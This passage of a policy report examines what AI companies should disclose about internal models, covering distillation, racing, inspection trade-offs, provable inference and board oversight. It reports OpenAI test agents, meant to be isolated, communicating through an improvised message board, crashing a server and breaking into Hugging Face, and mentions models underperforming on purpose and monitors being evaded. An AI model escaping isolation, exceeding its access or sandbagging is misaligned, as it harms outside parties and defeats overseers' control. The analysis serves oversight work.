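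A rival's supply of chips limits how much it can gain from a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from methods, this means effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A company one year behind in both would have a fifteenth of the leader's effective compute. A complete leak of methods would raise that to a fifth. At fifteenfold growth a year, a fivefold gap takes about seven months to close, so the leak would cut the company's lag from twelve months to seven. That would be a serious loss for the leader, but it would keep more than half of its lead. The loss would be greater for a company whose lead comes mainly from methods, as Anthropic's may.

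RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the strictest of RAND's five security levels, staff could work on protected insights only at approved sites with living quarters, and their travel would be limited. These measures would make spying harder, but they would also leave fewer employees able to recognise a suspicious project, as Forethought fears. A company that adopts them for good reasons therefore needs more outside checks.

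### Distillation requires access to a model

Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing its weights or the company's secret methods. In distillation, they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. They only need to be able to use the model, with or without permission.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi models on the outputs of 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable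 5. The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies thought political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but didn't direct it.

The agencies' accusation followed similar ones from American companies. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, describes disclosures in February 2026 about more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged some 16 million messages with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

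China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common, neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It also accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

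The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. The US agencies accept that it is common in legitimate research but object to its scale and to the deception involved. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), is better evidence than either government's word. According to the review, Chinese organisations had found increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs. How much they gained is less clear. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

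However much they gained, distillation is an argument against releasing a model, but hardly one against reporting on it. A test score contains no answers to train on, and a long report might print a few hundred sample answers, a tiny fraction of 16 million exchanges. Outsiders can't distil a model that only the company's staff can query, unless access leaks, as it did from xAI. The risk does apply to Kokotajlo's proposal to let ten thousand outside researchers use internal models, though he wants the companies to monitor that use.

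Distillation also gives companies a reason to delay or cancel releases. If they do, the public will see less of what the best models can do, and reports will matter more.

### Tipping off rivals and speeding up the race

Rivals can sometimes copy a method without first knowing how it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "observability" to mean how easily outsiders can detect an insight from a system's behaviour or other signs. Some training tricks leave no trace, but the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was easy to notice and copy once people could see such models working.

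If a company reports that an internal model can run a research project for a month without help, competitors learn that this is possible. If the company adds that the improvement came from a new kind of practice exercise, they also learn where to look. Explaining how a model improved therefore usually reveals more than reporting what it can do. Competitors would probably have learned either fact when the company released the model, so a company that discloses early gives up the months of secrecy before release. By RAND's figures, getting all of a leader's methods four months early is worth about as much as having 1.4 times the computing power, and a hint about one method is worth less.

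*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known account of the racing problem. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can compete near the front. In a close race, a leader that pauses for safety work may lose its lead to a less careful team. Bostrom gives the example of a finished AI system that needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A team would face the same risk if its safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom acknowledges that a closer race also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

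Bostrom didn't conclude that secrecy is best. He judged each kind of openness separately:

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Safety techniques and risks | good, as long as sharing them doesn't reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | generally welcome, because it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared goals |
| Capabilities and expected progress | mixed, because it helps society to prepare and to oversee developers but may intensify the race |
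| Science and source code | probably beneficial at first, but dangerous near the end of the race, when it would make the competition closer |

Overall, he favoured partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a developer's plans and goals. Supporters of disclosure mostly want to know about the capabilities, plans and governance involved in internal deployment. His detailed argument about racing mainly concerns shared science and code, which they rarely ask for.

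It is uncertain whether news of a capability would by itself make companies race harder. Kokotajlo thinks they are already going about as fast as they can, which would leave little room to speed up. Accurate figures could also dissuade a company from cutting corners if it had overestimated a rival's lead. But a government that learned it was far behind might start spending on a scale that no company could match. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily published scores for unreleased models, which suggests they didn't think the scores would help competitors much, though they may have accepted some disadvantage in return for publicity.

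### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a weakness informs both the people who might exploit it and the people who might fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge which group gains more. Attackers' gain depends on whether they would have found the information anyway and whether they have the skills and resources to use it. Defenders' gain depends on whether they already knew about the weakness, how many more people will now work on a solution, whether one exists and how much it costs to put in place.

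Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, automatic updates spread it, and attackers might well have discovered the flaw themselves. Flaws in physical locks do badly because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Nuclear technology does even worse, because knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

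Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research was often more like research on physical locks than on software, because the weaknesses it exposed were hard to patch. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in computer security.

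Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a new training method, that probably means a well-funded company with plenty of chips that trails the leaders. A criminal gang couldn't use the method, and the leader's closest competitor may already have it. Publishing code and weights helps less capable people as well. OpenAI at first held back the full weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, out of concern about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that their success doesn't mean every wrongdoer could do the same.

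Their conclusion concerns only the security effects of releasing papers, code and trained models. They mention that openness also helps outsiders hold AI laboratories accountable, but they don't try to weigh that benefit. Reports about internal models do better on their test. If a company announces that it has a model unusually good at hacking, criminals get no tool or method, while the people who maintain software for hospitals and banks get a reason to secure it sooner. The announcement would add little only if those defenders already expected such a model.

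Criminals could use a report that describes a working way around a model's safeguards the day it is published. Computer security researchers usually tell the developer about a weakness privately, then wait to publish until there has been time to fix it. This works less well for AI if developers can't fully fix the weakness. In that case, overseers may need to know about the problem long before it is safe to publish the details.

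### Obscurity, embarrassment and poor security

Computer security experts have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw lessons for AI from that debate, which they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs. He argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. Later experience supported him. When the US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods, it publishes every candidate in full so that anyone can attack it, which makes the methods that survive more trustworthy.

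Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can slow attackers down, but they oppose relying on secrecy because it gives designers a false sense of safety and keeps away people who would find their mistakes. They don't ask anyone to publish every detail, and they favour telling different people at different times.

This argument is stronger against some of the five claims than others. Kerckhoffs wanted the design of a cipher to withstand exposure, but users still had to keep the key secret. Weights are like the key, so a company can let outsiders examine how it protects them without letting anyone copy them. Algorithmic insights don't fit the comparison, because a rival wants the design itself. Hall and colleagues point out that measures of AI performance also differ from ciphers, because a published measure can stop being useful once developers start optimising for it. Their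 history of "anonymous" data also shows the risk of publishing hastily. Companies such as Netflix and AOL published customers' records with the names removed, and by the time researchers showed how to identify people in them, nobody could take the data back.

Companies can also cite security to protect their commercial interests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of a general improvement in AI usually hurts the company that invented it, but they call the effect on society "highly contested". A company has a financial reason to hide a technique that halves the cost of training, whether or not disclosure would endanger anyone. Keeping such techniques from competitors is fair, since companies might invest less in research if rivals could copy the results for free. But that doesn't justify withholding information about a model's capabilities from a regulator who will keep it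 confidential.

Embarrassment is an even weaker reason to withhold information. Companies are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents like the attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites. Publishing the number for each company wouldn't help a thief find the weights or a competitor train a model, but a company could lose customers over it. Hall and colleagues report that developers have told some AI researchers to redact parts of their findings, and that security researchers still face legal threats for reporting flaws. These cases suggest that a company withholding information should have to say which harm it fears, who would cause it and which fact would help them, though they don't prove that any particular redaction is dishonest, including those Anthropic made in METR's assessment.

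Secrecy can weaken security. If outsiders can't see that a company protects its models badly, the company has less reason to pay for better protection, a problem economists call moral hazard. AI Frontiers gives further reasons to expect companies to underinvest. The strictest measures cost a lot and slow down research, and some security work, such as fixing bugs in widely used open-source software, helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it. Good protection also takes years to build, so a company that waits for a break-in will start too late.

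Google made a useful disclosure when it wrote in the model card for Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, that its security was in line with level 2 of RAND's five levels for protecting weights. RAND designed level 2 to stop most attacks by a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. It takes level 4 to stop most routine operations by leading intelligence services, which RAND pictures as a hundred specialists with a year and $10 million. Google's statement therefore suggested that a capable state could probably steal the model. Such a state would have learned little from the disclosure, because its hackers could test Google's defences themselves, but legislators and customers had no other easy way to find out.

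AI Frontiers warns about theft by China as strongly as opponents of disclosure do, but it wants the US government to require companies to report more about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they plan to protect them. It also wants the government to share intelligence about attackers and stage mock attacks on the companies' defences. To direct that help where it is needed, officials need to know which companies have the most dangerous models and how well those companies guard them.

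## Which facts overseers need and which ones leak secrets

An official checking how well a company guards its models needs some of the same facts as a thief. Similarly, arms inspectors who search a military base can confirm that it holds no banned missiles, but they may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a mathematical model of this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which helps explain why some facts about internal AI are easier to share than others.

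### When both sides can accept inspections

In the model, state B could secretly build a weapon, and state A might go to war or build up its own forces in response. Both would be better off with a deal in which B stays unarmed and A makes concessions in return. If A's spies can't tell whether B is cheating, B has to let inspectors in. The inspectors must catch cheating often enough to deter B, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, they mustn't learn so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal. Let τ be the chance that A detects a weapons programme in a given year. A deal with inspectors is then possible only if

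τ_min ≤ τ_max

where τ_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters B, and τ_max is the highest that B can safely allow.

A toy example shows where the two limits come from. Suppose A and B share something worth one point a year, and a point next year is worth 0.9 points today (δ = 0.9). All the years together are then worth 10 points. If they fought now, A would end up with 6 points and B with 3, so a deal saves them 1 point (S = 1). B's weapons programme costs 0.1 points a year (k = 0.1) and has a 20% chance of succeeding each year (λ = 0.2). Success would raise what B could get by fighting from 3 points to 8, a gain of 5 (G = 5). Secret cheating doesn't pay if

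δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain, 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose. A can withdraw concessions worth at most 1 point, and will do so if the weapon appears or if inspectors detect the programme first. With these numbers, τ has to be at least 0.86.

The security requirement limits what A may learn. A will keep the deal only if it is worth at least as much as fighting, and B only if it is worth at least as much as expelling the inspectors and arming openly. There is enough for both if

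1 + δW + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the 10 points available, and the 1 is this year's point, which the two states already share. E is what B can expect from arming openly, 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) − 0.1 = 3.5 points. W is what A could get by fighting using the inspectors' information. W can't exceed about 6.1, so inspections may improve A's prospects only slightly.

Suppose the weapon requires one large factory. Inspectors who watch the factory catch cheating 90% of the time and learn little else, so W rises only from 6 to 6.05. B's prospects in a fight fall a little, which raises τ_min to about 0.87, but 90% is still enough for the deal to work. Now suppose B could build the weapon in a small workshop on any military base. To catch cheating 90% of the time, inspectors would have to search the bases, and W would rise to 6.5. If the most thorough inspections that keep W within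 6.1 catch cheating only half the time, τ_max is 0.5, which is well below τ_min, so no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was complying, some deal would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. Deals fail because inspectors also see other secrets. In their main example, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

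The model is about states, so applying it to AI companies is an extension. A state can turn inspectors away, but a government can order a company to answer questions. In the model, the inspector is also the enemy. An AI company's overseer is usually a different party from the rival or thief it fears, so the company can inform the overseer without informing them, as long as the overseer keeps the secret. What Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, those an inspector can't help seeing while checking something else, still matter for AI companies. An overseer can learn how many people can use an AI model while seeing little else that is secret, but one who watches how the model helps to train its successor will also see the training method.

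### Four kinds of facts about internal models

Charnock and colleagues sort the facts that companies could disclose into four categories:

| Category | Sample disclosures | Benefit | Cost | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | scores on tests of AI research and programming; how internal models differ from public ones; which public models they are related to; the share of computing they use | shows how fast AI is advancing inside the company and where it may be dangerous | reveals strategy, such as a new training run; may make rivals race | publish model relationships after a short delay; summarise computing figures, or give them to outsiders in confidence |
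| Usage | which tasks models do; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work experts review | shows how much harm an accident could do | reveals working methods and new uses; attracts criticism | publish a broad summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | lets outside experts find weaknesses | helps attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade safeguards | publish redacted documents and send full ones through secure channels |
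| Governance | forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; what the company does about bad behaviour | shows who controls the models and whether anyone would act on a warning | embarrasses the company; may discourage it from looking for problems | publish a summary and keep detailed reviews confidential |

Some of these remedies also remove much of the benefit of disclosure. A public summary that says a company uses AI for "coding assistance" reveals no secrets, but readers could have guessed that much. The useful details are how long the models work alone and which parts of training they can change. Charnock and colleagues would give the more sensitive of these details only to trusted outsiders. The public summary of usage would then serve mainly as a record that someone can later compare with the facts.

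Capabilities are easier to summarise, since a company can warn of a model's hacking ability without explaining how it trained the model. Test scores are less helpful than they look, because the harder tests are difficult to run reliably and the best models may score near the maximum. Charnock and colleagues suggest companies report scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

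Safety mitigations include alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing alignment training rarely reveals a specific weakness, but describing a monitoring system may show people how to evade it. A company could still publish the share of planted attacks its monitors caught without revealing which ones they missed.

Governance disclosures mostly risk embarrassing the company. Anthropic has said that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using the model widely inside the company. Readers can use that figure to judge whether the testing was long enough, and it is of no use to a thief. Charnock and colleagues raise two subtler objections. A company that must publish what it finds may examine itself less closely, and one that can read its competitors' reports may use their weaker rules to excuse its own.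 Confidential reviews help with both problems, but they remove the public pressure that might make a company improve.

Because the full list would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

1. Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor its models for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. Broadly, how do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
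3. What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The choice is only partly justified. Charnock and colleagues wanted questions with large benefits and small burdens, but they argue mostly that the burdens are small, because companies already publish some of this information or must report it under existing rules. The question about capabilities clearly belongs, since an overseer who doesn't know that a model is unusually dangerous can't ask sensible questions about its safeguards. The review figure is also valuable because it shows how likely people are to catch mistakes or sabotage in training. It needs a careful definition, though, because a company could report that experts reviewed every change even if they spent ten seconds on each.

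The questions about monitoring and mitigations overlap, and specific answers to them are the most likely to help an attacker. None of the four priority questions covers who can use the models. That question is on the longer list, where Charnock and colleagues ask only for an approximate number of employees, their seniority and any restrictions by level. The answer reveals almost nothing about how a model works, and it bears directly on the danger of exclusive access. This question would be a better priority than a second one about safeguards.

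### What the share of computing reveals

Computing power is the hardest item on the list to classify because overseers and rivals both want to know about it. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of a company's in-house AI use goes to models doing privileged work. They also argue that a shift of computing towards internal use can show how fast AI research is being automated, so the example here uses invented numbers for a broader measure, the share of all the company's chips that run internal models.

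A company with a million AI chips might use 22% of them (220,000) for its internal models in March and 36% (360,000) in June. If each copy of a model takes ten chips, the company would have gone from 22,000 copies to 36,000, all of which can work around the clock.

An overseer would infer that the company has found more valuable work for its models than whatever the extra 140,000 chips did before, and would then ask what that work is and who checks it. Tests from March may also understate what the same models can do in June with more computing power. The chip count is most useful alongside a list of projects. If the listed projects account for 310,000 chips, the company has to explain the other 50,000, some of which might be running an executive's private copy of a model.

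A rival would notice the same jump. It would learn nothing about how the model works, but it might guess that a stronger model arrived in the spring and was good enough at research to justify the chips. It might then move its own chips to internal research. It might also guess that the company was short of computing power for customers and try to win those customers.

The company can blur the figure in several ways:

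| What the company reports | What an overseer can infer | What a rival can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% and 36%, immediately | a large shift, which can be compared with the project list | a large shift, in time to react |
| 20% and 40%, rounded to the nearest 10 points | a large shift, but not the unexplained 50,000 chips | a larger shift than really happened |
| 25% both times, rounded to the nearest 25 points | no change | no change |
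| "up 64%", with no starting level | the speed of the change but not its scale | the speed of the change, but not how the company divides its chips |
| 22% and 36%, six months late | what happened, probably too late to intervene | what happened, probably after the advantage has shrunk |

Rounding to the nearest 10 points is a poor compromise here. It turns a rise of 14 points into one of 20, which could alarm a rival more than the true figure would, and it hides the unexplained project, which uses only 5% of the chips. Coarser rounding would protect the secret only by removing the information overseers need. A delay suits public reports better than reports to a regulator, because the company may have released the model by the time the public report comes out, while a regulator may need to step in sooner.

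A company can give a regulator exact figures immediately and publish rounded ones later, since no single version suits both the regulator and the public. Whether this is safe depends on how well the regulator keeps secrets.

The averaging period matters too. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging over the month before publication. With quarterly reports, a company could devote 60% of its chips to internal models in April and May, cut that to 22% in June, and truthfully report 22%. The average for the whole quarter would be 47%.

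### Confirming a claim without handing over the model

A company could also lie. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. That risk deters lying only if someone may eventually learn the truth. Outside evaluators such as METR can test an internal model directly, and cryptography could provide evidence for some claims without giving anyone the model's weights.

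In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model produced a reply. "Inference" means running a trained model. The method has four steps:

1. The company calculates a short fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. It can't later swap in different weights without failing the check, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.
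2. The model answers a prompt in the usual way.
3. The company turns a record of the calculation into a proof. Roughly speaking, it encodes the record so that a single false step causes errors throughout, then reveals a few randomly chosen pieces in a form that hides the weights.
4. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check them on an ordinary computer.

*Sable* (2026), a paper on a similar system, states the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, F is the model's calculation, W is the set of weights behind the fingerprint, x is the prompt, and r is a random number that the company didn't choose. A model's word choices are partly random, so a company that could choose r might try different values until it got a reply it liked. The proof convinces the checker that the equation holds without revealing W.

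An evaluator could use this to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company's staff use. A company could also prove a test score by attaching a proof to every answer. The proofs would show that the named model gave those answers, but the model might still have done badly on purpose.

The main obstacle is the chip time these proofs require. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving a reply took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times as much when compared with the model at its busiest. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's openly available 400-billion-parameter model. One H100 chip proved about 110 tokens, or word fragments, per second, and checking a proof took about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens,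 according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. As recently as September, *Beyond Training* (2026) described such proofs as still needing research and development before anyone could use them for frontier models.

A company would only have to prove some of its replies. At 72 times the cost, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the bill for running the model. Internal research agents raise a different problem, because they may work for hours and FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

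FlashProve also proves a slightly different calculation from the one a company would normally run, because its version of the model uses whole numbers instead of rounded decimals. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that the two can diverge over long texts, in which case an honest company couldn't produce a proof. Song's alternative checks random samples of the calculation the company actually ran. But at the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the work and still pass, and stricter settings require more computation.

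Anthropic doesn't guarantee that FlashProve's paper, formal proofs and code describe exactly the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress", and no company, including Anthropic, plans to deploy it yet (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*).

Secure hardware could provide similar evidence without a separate mathematical proof for each reply. Some chips can measure the software and model they load, keep both encrypted, and use a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of what they are running. An overseer could check the signature without seeing the weights. Irregular, a company that worked with Anthropic on a white paper about such systems, describes them as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

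This requires trusting the manufacturer and how it protects the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that these chips offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and that current systems are usually unsuitable for the largest models. The company under inspection owns the building and the chips and could attempt such attacks, so secure hardware is more convincing against an outside hacker than against a company determined to deceive its regulator.

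Neither method can confirm most items on the disclosure list. A proof about a reply can't show whether an expert read a code change carefully, who had the password to a model, or whether managers acted on a warning. To check those, overseers still need documents, interviews and access to the company.

### Finding models that nobody declared

Proofs about a declared model give no evidence about whether an undeclared one exists. A company could attach a valid proof to every reply from its approved model while running a stronger model on other chips. Song says explicitly that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the company has a valid record of the calculation, not which chip performed it. To check that a company's chips run only approved models, a use that news reports on FlashProve suggest, regulators would also need an account of what all the chips were doing.

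*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how to build such an account. The system is designed for an agreement between rival states that would require approval for each model before use, even if only its developer used it. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record the traffic and make fingerprints of the records. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, while the company kept the records. The inspectors would later pick some fingerprints at random, and the company would have to open the matching records inside a sealed computer system. That system would compare the records with the list of approved models and release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

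An undeclared model running in the data centre would leave records that match nothing on the list. If 1% of the records came from such a model and inspectors opened 500 at random, they would have a 0.99^500 chance of missing it, or about 0.7%. If the model produced only one record in 10,000, they would miss it about 95% of the time. Random checks should therefore catch a large secret research project but could easily miss a few questions put to a private copy.

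According to the draft, totals such as the share of computing used for training aren't enough to expose covert work. The same applies to the share used by internal models. A company could hide an undeclared project under an approved heading, and the total would still add up. Totals can help overseers notice a discrepancy, but someone then has to look at individual jobs.

Power sensors are a cheaper way to get totals. An inspector could compare a data centre's electricity use with the work the company says it did there. The workshop report notes that such sensors give a noisy, coarse picture, which can be an advantage because it reveals few commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they have a low chance of detecting violations but do little harm to security, so they work best as a supplement to random checks.

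Inspections don't have to catch every violation to deter most companies. The draft uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is a bad bet when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If a company would gain $1 billion from a secret model and lose $5 billion if caught, a detection chance above 20% is enough. The threat of a penalty is less likely to deter someone who hopes to seize power, because they may expect to escape it if they succeed. Inspectors have to find that person's model before it is used.

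The recording devices also cover only data centres the inspectors know about, so a company could avoid them by renting chips elsewhere under another name. Investigators could check for this by comparing the declared sites with chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills. They could also ask which older models helped to train each new one, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, and look for any missing from the company's list.

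No such system is ready to install, and the draft's version also needs guards and regular physical inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research now can reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. A government overseeing its own companies has an easier task than two hostile states monitoring each other, since it can demand records and question staff under oath.

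People may notice things that instruments miss. For years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

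## Informing the board and protecting employees who report

Directors and employees already know some of a company's secrets, so telling them about internal models adds less risk than telling anyone else. Telling directors adds the least risk because there are so few of them. Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI had four members in late 2025. Directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, and Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets them inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their job. They can also judge whether a model is too dangerous to use without knowing how the company trained it, which is what rivals most want to know.

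To work as a check, a board has to know which models the company uses internally and for what, and some of its members have to understand the technical evidence. It also has to be independent of the chief executive and have the power to stop a deployment.

### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright.

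This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. The launch was also relatively quiet, as the South China Morning Post points out, so managers may not have thought it worth the board's time. But a board that learns only what managers consider important can't check their judgement. The directors could at least read about ChatGPT because it was a public product, but they would have seen no announcement if OpenAI had kept it for internal use.

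The board fired Altman in November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to Silicon UK. Employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Toner and other directors left. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't make the decision last. Saying so little probably didn't help, because employees were being asked to accept a drastic step without seeing the evidence. Stopping one internal model would be less drastic, although researchers who depend on it might still resist.

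### What OpenAI's safety committee can see and stop

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment" and has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

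The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so the committee has some technical competence. Kolter is entitled to attend every meeting of the company's board and to receive everything the company regularly shares with the board, plus anything else it shares with the board about AI safety. But if managers don't tell the board about an internal model, he won't receive any information about it this way. The committee can presumably ask questions under its general power of oversight, but it would have to suspect that the model existed.

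It is also unclear whether the committee can stop internal use. The memorandum mentions halting the "release" of models, which may not include letting employees use them. The approval right could cover internal use, but that depends on what counts as a safety and security matter, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates the right.

The committee has used its powers, at least over releases. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that it could request delays but, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, wouldn't say whether it had ever stopped a release. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had caused others. He said it had met no pushback.

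The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test because it involved unreleased models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pieced together what happened before the attack. From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face.

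Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these warnings in time to use its powers. If it did and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but that oversight comes after the damage has been done.

The committee's independence is also incomplete. Altman left it in 2024, but in September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found that it had not named one after ten months. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own. The committee may have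 help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives some control to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five seats are meant for people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public offering. They don't manage the company or set its strategy, but if they dislike how it uses an internal model, they can advise its leaders or replace directors.

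Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation. Using a model in-house doesn't transfer it to anyone, so Anthropic probably doesn't have to notify the trust about it. The trustees may have other rights to information, but the trust agreement was still unpublished when the post appeared in early October. Anthropic's directors are better placed than its trustees because they can ask for company records themselves.

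The trust's majority on the board has been fragile. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May. As loops notes, the trustees still hadn't replaced him in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for more than four months he could have won a vote that every director chosen by the trust opposed.

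Trustees might also hesitate to challenge Anthropic if they hope to work there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). This doesn't show that he was a lenient trustee.

The trust also seems to have lost technical expertise. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

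When the share sale is complete, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The co-founders won't choose the trust's directors, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust if employees join them. If he is right, employees could restrain the founders by withholding their support, though in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive.

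### A board for internal deployment

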